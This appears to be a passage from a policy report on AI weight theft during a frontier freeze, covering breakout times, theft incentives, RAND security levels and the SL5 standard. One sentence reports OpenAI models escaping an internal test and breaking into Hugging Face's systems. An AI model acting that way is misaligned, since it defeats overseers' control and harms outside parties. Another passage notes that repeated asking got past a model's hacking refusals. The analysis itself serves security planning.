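METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the rule in *AI 2027* that algorithms account for half of progress, algorithms would be improving about 2.4 times as fast as before.

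These numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. METR's index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the recent gain (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI-led research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably played a large part in late 2025.

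Anthropic's estimates were somewhat lower. Its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5, and its documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic has not released. In informal polls, staff using the strongest of these estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. If the twelvefold gain is taken at face value, it would pass the 15 per cent test in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation only if Anthropic's models had gained fewer than about 17 ECI points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 had already gained 16, and the newest internal models are presumably stronger.

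METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This bears on the dispute over compute, but METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and that it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as a sign that AI may be less than a year from improving itself without human help, if one naively extrapolates the trend. He also notes that some well-informed forecasters had expected much less, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

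A thief who stole Anthropic's models would not automatically gain its multiplier. Anthropic has far more chips than the hidden cluster, and its researchers mostly use the models as assistants, so part of the speedup comes from expert staff whom the thief would lack. According to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that explaining what drives the speedup would give others a roadmap. A thief who took only the weights would not have that roadmap, though the model might help reconstruct it.

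### The theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes such a theft in a fictional race between an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026, OpenBrain's Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent, and China could speed up its own research by nearly as much if it stole the weights. By the middle of the year, Chinese intelligence thinks it could steal them, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Instead of stealing Agent-1, China's leaders wait for a better model, even though it may be harder to steal. In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress, and China steals it in February.

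A thief with a long way to go can finish sooner by waiting to steal a stronger model, provided that the later theft succeeds. Suppose DeepCent could steal Agent-1 now for a research speed multiplier of 1.5, or Agent-2 eight months later for a multiplier of 3. If its remaining research would take 12 months unaided, stealing Agent-1 would cut that to eight months. Waiting for Agent-2 would cut it to a little over nine, because the first eight months would pass at human speed. If the research would take 24 months unaided, stealing Agent-1 would cut it to 16 months and waiting would cut it to about 13. The two options take equally long when the unaided research would take 16 months.

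In the story, one of OpenBrain's monitoring agents notices an unusual transfer of data. The White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage because DeepCent has cut its data centres off from outside networks. DeepCent doesn't benefit at once. Its main data centre zone has about two million H100-equivalents, half as many as OpenBrain has, and the chips are of mixed types that work together badly. DeepCent first uses Agent-2 to fix this, and within about a month it uses its chips almost as efficiently as OpenBrain does.

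In the baseline formula, a stolen model can therefore raise S, the useful speed of the chips, as well as the efficiency of the algorithms. The running example assumes that the hidden cluster gets 35 per cent of its chips' rated speed. If the stolen model raised that to 50 per cent, every training run would take 30 per cent less time. This kind of engineering gives quick, checkable results, and current models do best on work like that.

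Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a race rather than a breach of an agreement, however, and most of the differences favour the thief in their story. DeepCent works in the open with state backing and has 20 times as many chips as the hidden cluster. A small covert project would get less than a threefold speedup from the same model, unless labour could largely replace experiments.

### When theft alone brings breakout under a year

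If the multiplier is constant and applies to all the remaining work, breakout takes less than a year once the multiplier exceeds the number of years the project would need unaided. A project two years from the forbidden level needs a multiplier above 2, and one five years away needs a multiplier above 5. If the multiplier starts at 1 and grows exponentially, it has to reach about 5 to finish a two-year project in under a year, and about 17 to finish a three-year project in that time.

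Better algorithms reduce the computation a training run requires but don't make the chips faster, so the running example needs a more careful calculation. Suppose that the hidden cluster gives half its chips to training and the other half to copies and experiments, that all of the stolen model's training carries over, and that algorithms improve steadily throughout. The first column of numbers in the next table gives the yearly improvement in algorithms that would let the project finish in exactly 12 months. The other columns give the research multiplier needed to reach that rate, first for a team that could match the field's threefold yearly improvement unaided, and then for one that would manage only 1.5-fold unaided, the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for small-scale work.

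| Forbidden level | Improvement needed per year | Multiplier needed, team at 3-fold | Multiplier needed, team at 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP | none | 1 | 1 |
| 3 × 10^27 FLOP | 9-fold | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 71-fold | 3.9 | 10.5 |

For the nearby level, the head start is enough by itself to bring breakout under a year, since half of the cluster would finish in under five months. At 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the result depends as much on the team as on the model. The 2.4 multiplier derived from METR's study would be just enough for a covert team that could keep up with the whole field, which no small secret team could do. For the slower team, it would cut the time from about 27 months to 19. At 10^28 FLOP, a multiplier of 2.4 would be too low for either team. A model like today's best would therefore save a covert project many months, but it would bring breakout under a year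 only if the forbidden level were already close or METR's estimate were much too low.

A stricter definition of a dangerous model doesn't change this conclusion much. Clymer and colleagues set a threshold for AI that can improve itself to catastrophic capabilities within about a year, using "little compute" and a handful of people with generic technical skills. They define little compute as less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. If the best permitted model took 10^27 FLOP to train, that could mean nearly 10^29 FLOP, but the hidden cluster can do only about 1.1 × 10^27 in a year. A stolen model could therefore cross the threshold and still need more compute than this project could supply in time. A thief with the chips of a large state might have enough.

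The planners' estimates under Plan A already assume that the covert project uses AI researchers, so applying a multiplier to the earlier figures of 13 and 54 years would count the effect twice. Theft instead lets the project start from a more advanced model. In Gan's illustrative numbers, the first half of the progress from automated engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists takes 15 of the 18 months, so a project that stole a model from the halfway point would skip those 15 months. With Larsen's slowdown for small projects, a covert project with three million chips would then need a little over two years instead of 13, and one with 500,000 chips would need nine years instead of 54. At the low end of his range, the larger project would need about 14 months.

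## Why a leaked model stays at the top when the frontier is frozen

A cautious government might keep a stolen model for years and start a covert project only when relations with its rivals broke down. In today's race between AI companies, the copy would soon lose its value because newer models would surpass it. Under an agreement that freezes the frontier, nobody may lawfully build a better model, so the copy stays level with the best lawful models for as long as the freeze lasts.

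### A stolen model in a race and under a freeze

Suppose a thief had copied OpenAI's GPT-5 on the day of its release, 7 August 2025. It scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, higher than any rival. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153 in November. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored nearly 152, and three days later OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159. In less than nine months, the stolen model would have fallen nine points behind the best closed model, and a model that anyone could download for free would have caught up with it. The error margins on these scores are several points wide, so the dates of overtaking are approximate.

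The example fits the open-weight lag in 2026, which Epoch AI measures at four months, or six months on a stricter test. The lag starts on the last day a closed model was the best, and GPT-5 held first place for more than three months.

The next table applies the six-month lag to the running example, in which the stolen model took 10^27 FLOP to train. It assumes that effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year during a race, as before. Each figure is a lawful model's effective compute as a multiple of the stolen model's.

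| Months after the theft | Race: best closed model | Race: best open-weight model | Freeze: best lawful model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 24 | 144 | 42 | 1 |

After a year of racing, the thief would be better off downloading an open-weight model with 3.5 times the stolen copy's effective compute. If open-weight models lagged the frontier by four months, they would reach that lead two months sooner. If the frontier were frozen instead, the stolen copy would still match the best model anyone could lawfully use, even after ten years.

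A freeze also changes what a thief could sell the weights for. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a post he wrote quickly and with a race in mind, Banerjee suggests that other governments might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth much while open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He makes an exception for unreleased models, especially one that speeds up AI research. Under a freeze, a buyer could not expect a free equivalent within a few months, and the thief could sell the same file to several buyers.

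The argument is weaker for Plan A than for MIRI's halt. Plan A raises its ceiling until 2035, so later models would overtake a model stolen in 2031, though more slowly than in a race. It would freeze the frontier only during its pause from 2035 to 2040. MIRI's halt could last for decades, and its draft agreement leaves existing models in use.

A stolen copy's value also depends on whether companies may publish weights at the cap. If so, the lagging companies would presumably release an equivalent model within months, and the stolen copy would still be at the top but no longer scarce. Plan A would keep weights secret, which preserves the copy's value to the thief.

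### What makes an old copy more useful

The weights in a stolen file never change, but the same model can do more when its user has more compute. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task AI models can handle, based on the time a human would need. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handled tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours with ten million. A thief with enough compute to run five times as many tokens would therefore get a much more capable hacking tool from the same file.

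Compute gets cheaper as chips improve. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project published Plan A, one reader estimated that hardware and software each improve 100-fold to 1,000-fold in a decade. By that estimate, the cost of a $1 billion system would fall to between $1 million and $10 million during a five-year pause. The reader cited no evidence, and the estimate includes software gains that an agreement might prevent. At the same rates, hardware improvements alone would make the system 10 to 30 times cheaper over those five years.

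Fabio Frettoli Nimrais argues on the Effective Altruism Forum that as running costs fall, people who could not have used an open-weight model at release become able to use it. The same would apply to stolen models that are passed on.

An agreement could slow this process more easily than the others, because both proposals track new chips. A covert project would have to smuggle them or rely on chips it hid at the start. Another reader in the Plan A discussion thought most AI chips fail after about five years of use, so a hidden cluster would shrink during a long pause. But neither proposal stops every hidden purchase, and Plan A deliberately expands the world's supply of chips. A third reader, discussing a complete shutdown, wanted governments to ban research into more efficient chips as well.

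Better software around the model would be much harder to restrict. Lawful users of the permitted models would keep finding better prompts and building better tools, and would share many of them. A thief could apply these to the stolen copy without doing any AI research.

An unchanged model can also exploit new information, such as the security fixes that software companies continue to publish. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

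Further training would also improve the copy. A large run needs many chips, either in one place or spread across many small sites, and both proposals would forbid a large run without a license. The agreement slows this training only to the extent that inspectors can find the chips.

Algorithmic ideas are the hardest part to contain. According to RAND, a company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in Situational Awareness in 2024 that companies needed to protect these secrets years before they needed to protect weights to the same standard. MIRI's draft would ban the research that produces the ideas. Plan A would have companies publish them. To slow the arrival of new ones, it relies on companies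 having less reason to pay for research that rivals can read, and on regulators' power to refuse risky methods. According to one participant in the discussion, a Plan A author has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

### A head start that can shrink while the model stays on top

A stolen model keeps its rank during a freeze, but the time it saves a cheat can still fall. If algorithms keep improving and the covert project gets the improvements, it could train an equivalent model from scratch with much less computation. The table shows the hidden cluster's position three years into a freeze, assuming that the project does nothing until then, that all of the stolen training carries over, and that algorithms stop improving once training starts. The target is the distant forbidden level, at 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

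| Progress in algorithms during the three years | Time without the copy | Time with the copy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 months | 22 months | 11 months |
| 1.7-fold a year | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Threefold a year | 5 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 12 days |

The middle row assumes algorithmic progress at half the usual pace. A reader who doubted that regulators could run Plan A competently thought they would slow it by at most half, because officials would spend months arguing over each new technique while companies copied it.

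In the bottom row, the theft hardly matters, but only because the agreement has already failed. A cluster of 100,000 hidden chips could reach the forbidden level in five weeks without a stolen model. In the top row, the agreement has stopped research, so the stolen copy remains as useful as it was on the day of the theft. A successful ban on research therefore makes weight security more important, because it removes a cheater's other ways to save time.

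The table leaves out research that the thief could do with the copy. A project that ran the model for all three years instead of storing it might make some of the algorithmic progress itself.

### Why a copy at the cap matters if the cap is safe

Even if negotiators chose the cap because models below it are safe, a stolen one could still be dangerous, depending on what they meant by safe and whether the thief wants to use the model or improve it.

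A model may be safe only while its developer controls access to it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how a developer with that control can monitor use, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. Anyone who holds the weights escapes these controls and can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, sometimes refused hacking tasks in AISI's tests, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

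AISI also reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. An agreement that froze AI near that level would depend on the developers' controls to keep those abilities from criminals, and a stolen copy would have the abilities without the controls.

The harm from a leaked model over a long freeze depends on the kind of misuse. In a race, open-weight models lag the best closed models by a few months, which gives defenders time to use the closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A theft removes that interval. Under a freeze, defenders would have the same model as the thief and could use it year after year to find and repair weaknesses. If they did, the danger from hacking would probably decline. Help with biological weapons is different, because people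 can't be protected against a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

If a model would be harmless even with every safeguard removed, unmonitored use of it does little damage. But a harmless model at the cap can still shorten breakout by saving a covert project months of work on a dangerous one. Similarly, low-enriched uranium cannot be used to make a bomb, but most of the enrichment work needed for one has already been done. Once a thief has the weights, safeguards on the permitted models do not prevent them from being used this way.

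### What the thief gains over lawful users

A thief who copies the best permitted model only matches the capability of its lawful users. Lawful companies would also have more chips to run it on. Banerjee doubts that even a large state such as Russia could sell access to a stolen model as cheaply as OpenAI, which has more hardware and lower unit costs. So the theft gives no commercial lead, and any military or scientific advantage over the model's owner would have to come from using the model in ways that the agreement forbids.

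The exception is a model that only a few people are allowed to use. During Plan A's pause, expert-level AIs would work inside guarded data centres. A thief who took one would match the laboratories that run it and be ahead of everyone else.

The terms of the freeze determine how long the leader would keep its advantage without a theft. Governments could hold each company at its present level, or let the laggards catch up with the leader and then stop. If the laggards are allowed to catch up, stealing the leader's model saves a rival state a few months, since its own companies would soon build something as good. After that, a covert project in that state could try to steal a model from a domestic company, and would gain little from stealing a foreign one. Foreign theft would then matter most for states and groups without a strong laboratory of their own.

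Theft is far more valuable when each company must stay where it is. A company frozen six months behind the frontier would gain six months of progress that it could not lawfully make itself, and it would keep that gain throughout the freeze.

Losing a model trained above the cap before the agreement would be even worse. Suppose a company trained a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and negotiators then set the cap at 10^27 FLOP and ordered the stronger weights destroyed. A thief who had already copied them would have a better model than any lawful user, and under a freeze nobody could lawfully catch up. In the running example, the thief would already be past the nearby forbidden level, so the breakout time to that level would be zero. The distant level would be 11 months away, compared with 22 months from a model at the cap.

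A cap below today's frontier therefore increases breakout time only for parties that don't have a copy of the stronger models.

### Whether a pause uses up the leader's advantage

The participants in the Plan A discussion argued over whether a country that leads in AI would still lead after a pause, though they did not discuss stolen weights at length. If the country would lose its lead anyway, a theft harms it much less.

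One reader thought the scenario stops the race only about a year before superintelligence. The reader argued that China would surely refuse to stay a year behind and would insist on parity or the right to build up to it, so Americans would have "burned our entire lead" by the time the pause ended.

One of the scenario's authors replied that this was untrue, because by 2040 governments would have reliable lie detectors and ways to inspect AI work without exposing its secrets, and would be very confident that no covert project existed. Even without those tools, they would probably find a project of 500,000 chips, though the author was less sure of this. On this view, the lead is lost only if governments can catch a covert project only while it is diverting chips.

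The reader wasn't satisfied and gave the example of a pause, starting now, that allowed nothing stronger than Anthropic's Claude Mythos. China would presumably still build its own equivalent, and because Plan A makes research public, no company could then gain a new lead. If the deal collapsed, dozens of laboratories around the world might be able to build superintelligence, whereas before the pause Anthropic might have built it.

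The author's reply explains why a secret programme would stay behind, but the reader was mainly worried about programmes that catch up in the open, and there the reader has the better argument. A cap that lets every laboratory reach the same level removes the leader's advantage in models, though the leader may keep other advantages, above all in chips. Another participant thought China was so short of computing power that it would probably lose a race, which gave its leaders a reason to sign. Whether the United States would still have more chips when the pause ended depends on how the deal shared out new ones.

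Another commenter said that work would pile up during the pause. Researchers would keep studying in private in the hope that the pause would lift, engineers would build better tools for the permitted models, and chip makers would improve their hardware. Progress would surge when the pause ended, and governments would find it harder to supervise the larger number of laboratories close to the frontier than the two that lead today.

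One participant wanted to prevent this by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. Rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, so the end of a deal would be less dangerous. A Plan A author answered that a hidden cluster would then matter more. A covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage in Plan A's world, where lawful data centres are enormous. In a world that had destroyed many of its chips, the same project might have improved its algorithms 10-fold to 100-fold between 2030 and 2040, and be only a few years from automating AI research. A stolen model would match the best lawful models in either world, but it would be worth more to a thief in the second, because only there would the thief's cluster be among the largest.

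Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes Plan A as a way for both countries to gain time for safety work. A government that signs for this reason accepts that it will lose its lead in models, and a theft brings that loss forward by some months. A government that signs in the hope of restarting the race from in front would lose much more, because the theft would immediately erase its advantage in models and the freeze would prevent it from building a new one.

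## How long weights must stay secure under a multi-year cap

A stolen copy of the weights keeps its value throughout a freeze, so a developer has to keep the weights secret until the freeze ends. That means five years for Plan A's pause and perhaps several decades for MIRI's halt, compared with four to six months in a race. Security measures that are adequate for those few months may therefore be much too weak for a treaty.

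### How the risk adds up

Suppose a company has an 85 per cent chance of keeping its weights from a determined state for two years. That is the midpoint of a range from an online discussion of AI safety plans, in which one commenter defined "state-proof" security as a level at which a top-priority Chinese effort "would likely (80-90%) fail to steal the weights in 2 years". The commenter thought companies would need this level of security once AI made research ten times faster, and that they were not on track to have it.

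If the yearly risk of theft is constant and independent across years, it is just under 8 per cent, and the chance of keeping the weights safe for t years is 0.85^(t/2). The table compares this defence with a much stronger one, for a single company and for three companies that each hold a model at the cap. A thief needs only one of the three models, so the rows for three companies give the chance that all of them keep their weights.

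| Defence | 6 months | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company, 85% over two years | 96% | 85% | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| Three companies, 85% each over two years | 89% | 61% | 30% | 9% | under 1% |
| One company, 90% over ten years | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| Three companies, 90% each over ten years | 98% | 94% | 85% | 73% | 53% |

The defence will almost certainly last the six months that matter in a race, but it is more likely than not to fail during a ten-year cap. The commenter's full range, an 80 to 90 per cent chance of holding for two years, implies a 33 to 59 per cent chance of holding for ten.

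Negotiators could also set a target and work out the yearly risk it allows. A 90 per cent chance of keeping one company's weights safe for ten years allows a theft risk of about 1 per cent a year. For a 90 per cent chance that all three companies' weights stay safe over the same period, each company's risk can be only about 0.35 per cent a year.

### When the yearly risk changes

The risk of theft would change over time, partly because attackers improve. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, reports that the time from discovering a software flaw to confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI to strengthen attackers who have fewer resources than states, which would also increase the number of groups able to try. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #78* that in July 2026, OpenAI models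 escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Defenders also learn by repairing flaws and rehearsing attacks, and under a freeze they no longer have to rebuild their systems for a new model every few months. Suppose the yearly risk of theft starts at 8 per cent, as before. If it rises by a fifth each year, the chance of keeping the weights safe for ten years drops from 44 per cent to 10. If it falls by a fifth each year, the ten-year chance is 72 per cent, and the chance never goes below 69 per cent however long the freeze lasts. The weights are therefore likely to stay secret through a halt of several decades only if defenders keep improving faster than attackers.

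The three companies' risks would not be independent either. They buy chips, cloud services and security software from many of the same suppliers, so one flaw could expose all of them at once. Because failures would tend to happen together, the chance that no company loses any weights over five years would lie between the 30 per cent in the table and the 67 per cent for a single company. But an attacker can also pick the weakest company and use what it learns there against the others.

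Attackers also choose when to make their greatest effort. The commenter who gave the two-year range expected that companies might soon face a larger effort than any state had made before. A government preparing to leave an agreement would have a strong reason to make such an effort, so a ten-year average would be a poor guide to what happens in the year relations break down.

### RAND's five security levels

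To assign a percentage to a real company, analysts need to describe its defences, and most use the five security levels (SLs) from RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and rated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Each SL is the security a company needs to stop the corresponding class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of the defences |
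|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive access |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, access only through restricted software, two independent layers |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
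| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

These definitions don't specify a length of time. A company at SL5 could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations, but a state could mount several during a long cap. If "most" means three in four, and a state mounts one such operation every two years, the company has only a 24 per cent chance of stopping all five in a decade. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility ratings describe a single operation and so understate the total risk of many. Against ten attempts a year, a company would have to stop 999 in every 1,000 to keep its yearly risk of theft at 1 per cent.

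Independent layers help because an attacker has to get through all of them. If each of the eight layers had a 50 per cent chance of failing in a given year, all eight would fail together in 0.4 per cent of years. This calculation applies only if every route to the weights passes through all eight layers. RAND notes that strong software does not make up for weak physical security or a bribed employee, and that a forgotten copy on a less secure machine can defeat an otherwise thorough system. Risks from separate routes add up, so if the total yearly risk of theft were limited to 1 per cent and split equally among the 38 routes, each could contribute less than 0.03 per cent.

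In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

A second commenter in the online discussion, who had worked in formal security, thought the only way to get 80 per cent protection for two years against a state pursuing one of its highest priorities was not to create the target. The commenter said that RAND's list left out a whole set of standard espionage techniques and that companies would never accept the isolation it included. The commenter preferred to spend the effort on limiting the damage after a theft. Neither commenter offered data. If the second commenter is right, the table's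 first two rows are too optimistic and its last two are unachievable.

### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which gives a more detailed plan for the top level. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and includes engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The task force thanks security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI for contributions but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

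Thiergart and colleagues want a company to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the support of a state's infrastructure. Their main use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Besides the weights, they want to protect the research, the training data and the models' outputs, since a thief could use the outputs for distillation.

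The company would run its most valuable models on a network with no outside connection. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves" on that network, small groups of machines that run only tested and signed code. Researchers could experiment freely elsewhere on the network but could not write code interactively inside an enclave. Each enclave would sit in one building, and physical limits on its outgoing data would stop anyone from copying the weights out quickly even if other defences failed. Staff would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives.

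The draft concentrates on the measures that take years to prepare:

- **Buildings.** Companies would build the protected rooms largely to American rules for handling top-secret intelligence, with shielding against radio emissions and no wireless devices.
- **Chips.** Manufacturers need years to develop security features, and a customer has to ask for them while the design is still open.
- **Staff.** Companies would have to set up vetting, monitoring and rules for working in pairs.

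The target is to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, meaning that a company could switch it on within six months of deciding to. Reaching the target would not in itself put any company at SL5. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, SL5 will probably not be in place before AI can automate AI research unless current practices change.

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an adversary has planted to corrupt a model. They also doubt whether encryption can protect long-distance links between enclaves against a state. If it can't, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites.

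The design also covers only development, training and internal use. RAND made a similar exception for models that serve customers, and called for more research on how to run those at SL5. This is a problem for MIRI's draft agreement, which would let people keep using existing models. The best permitted model might serve the public for decades with security below SL5. Plan A's pause fits SL5 better because its expert-level AIs would work inside guarded data centres.

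### Where the laboratories stand

According to *Security*, a talk by a leader of the SL5 effort, no leading laboratory publishes its security level, and researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives the best outside estimate for 2026, placing the leading companies at roughly SL3, a level meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. Anthropic has gone further in places. It allows only approved software to run, an SL4 measure, and limits outgoing data, though through the network instead of the hardware that SL4 calls for. OpenAI may be taking similar steps but has published less. Anthropic's published roadmap shows a gap between its present security and what it wants to reach within about a year.

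Before 2026, Anthropic had promised more. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside review, found that Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect weights from states, while Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. Anthropic meant to have this protection in place by the time AI dramatically accelerated progress, which the review equates with algorithms improving about 2.5 times as fast. The reviewer thought Anthropic was not on track. By the rough calculation from METR's November study, AI has already made Anthropic's algorithms improve about 2.4 times as fast. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so the old promise may no longer apply, but the reason for it is now stronger.

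Companies also have to protect models other than their best-known one, including versions without safeguards for testing, versions with extra hacking skills for approved customers, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that companies list all of these and first strengthen protection of the most dangerous ones enough to stop standard state operations. OpenAI says that models at its highest risk level need extra security even during development, but it has not described this security in any detail.

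*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concludes that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether AI companies' claims about safety and security are accurate. Under an agreement, one government would need assurance that such claims by companies in the other's territory are true.

### Known thefts and leaks

Nobody has publicly documented a state stealing a frontier model's weights. RAND counts one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Meta's language model appeared online in early 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024.

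Other incidents exposed related secrets or gave outsiders access, with no reported loss of weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned details of its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April a group of unauthorised users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access on the day its limited release began. The alleged theft from an American AI data centre that Gladstone described may also belong on this list.

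At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to request records of every known attempt to reach their weights. Alper of Reuters reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights are known, while there are many reports of distillation. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, which can be done without the weights. The report has a classified annex, so its public findings may not include everything the committees know.

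The lack of publicly known thefts is weak evidence that the yearly risk is low. If each of the five companies that Khanna wrote to had held frontier weights for three years without a theft, those fifteen company-years would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a yearly risk per company as high as 18 per cent. At that rate, a company would have about a 14 per cent chance of going a decade without a theft. There may also have been thefts that never became public. According to RAND, most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years, and national security officials told its researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about never became public.

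Other closely guarded secrets have a mixed record. SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, yet the National Security Agency and the CIA both lost hacking tools or other secrets that they presumably guarded with great care. RAND also lists severe breaches of Iran's nuclear programme and of American nuclear power plants. But it describes states that kept new hacking techniques secret for years or even decades, though such techniques are easier to protect than a model that thousands of people use every day. These cases show that weights could either be stolen or stay secure over a long cap, but RAND does not calculate a failure rate from them.

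### What lowers the risk over years

Reducing the number of copies and sites is the most direct measure, since every copy adds another route to the weights. RAND treats central storage as a precondition for most other controls. Some of its experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a small number unnecessary or unworkable. A group of 30 that replaces a tenth of its members every year will have given about 60 people access over a decade, and those who have left remain a security concern. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore impose restrictions on the most trusted staff even after they leave. They would also require two people for important operations on the weights.

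Limits on outgoing data work because weights are large and answers are short. If a thief could send out one megabyte a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 12 days to copy. Over ten years, the thief would need only about 3.2 kilobytes a second, roughly 500 words of text, and could shorten the job by compressing the weights. A busy model sends out far more than that in its answers, so a limit that would stop a quick theft cannot by itself stop one spread over years. The company also has to check what leaves. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits help much at all.

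Confidential computing uses special hardware to keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that uses them. Nearly all of RAND's experts considered it an important next step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer around them to keep their memory isolated, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs can withstand physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.

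Offline storage is the strongest of these protections, but it works only for models that nobody needs to run. Weights on a disconnected machine in a guarded room have no network route out, so the remaining risks are insiders and physical theft. Offline storage suits models that companies trained above the cap before an agreement, if the parties refuse to destroy them.

Some of these measures would also help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart want to limit data flow between groups of chips to prevent secret training runs, which would also slow the theft of weights. They also suggest keeping the weights inside a closely watched data centre so that inspectors can monitor every copy in use. But inspection creates its own risk of leaks. One way to check a company's records is to rerun some of its work, and inspectors would need to do this in a data centre that both governments trusted to be secure.

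These measures protect the ideas behind the models less than they protect the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal those ideas and proposes a separate five-level scale for securing them.

### If security arrives after the cap begins

In Plan A, governments sign in 2029, when SL5 might only just be available. An agreement signed sooner would start with companies' current security, and later improvements could not recover stolen copies of the weights.

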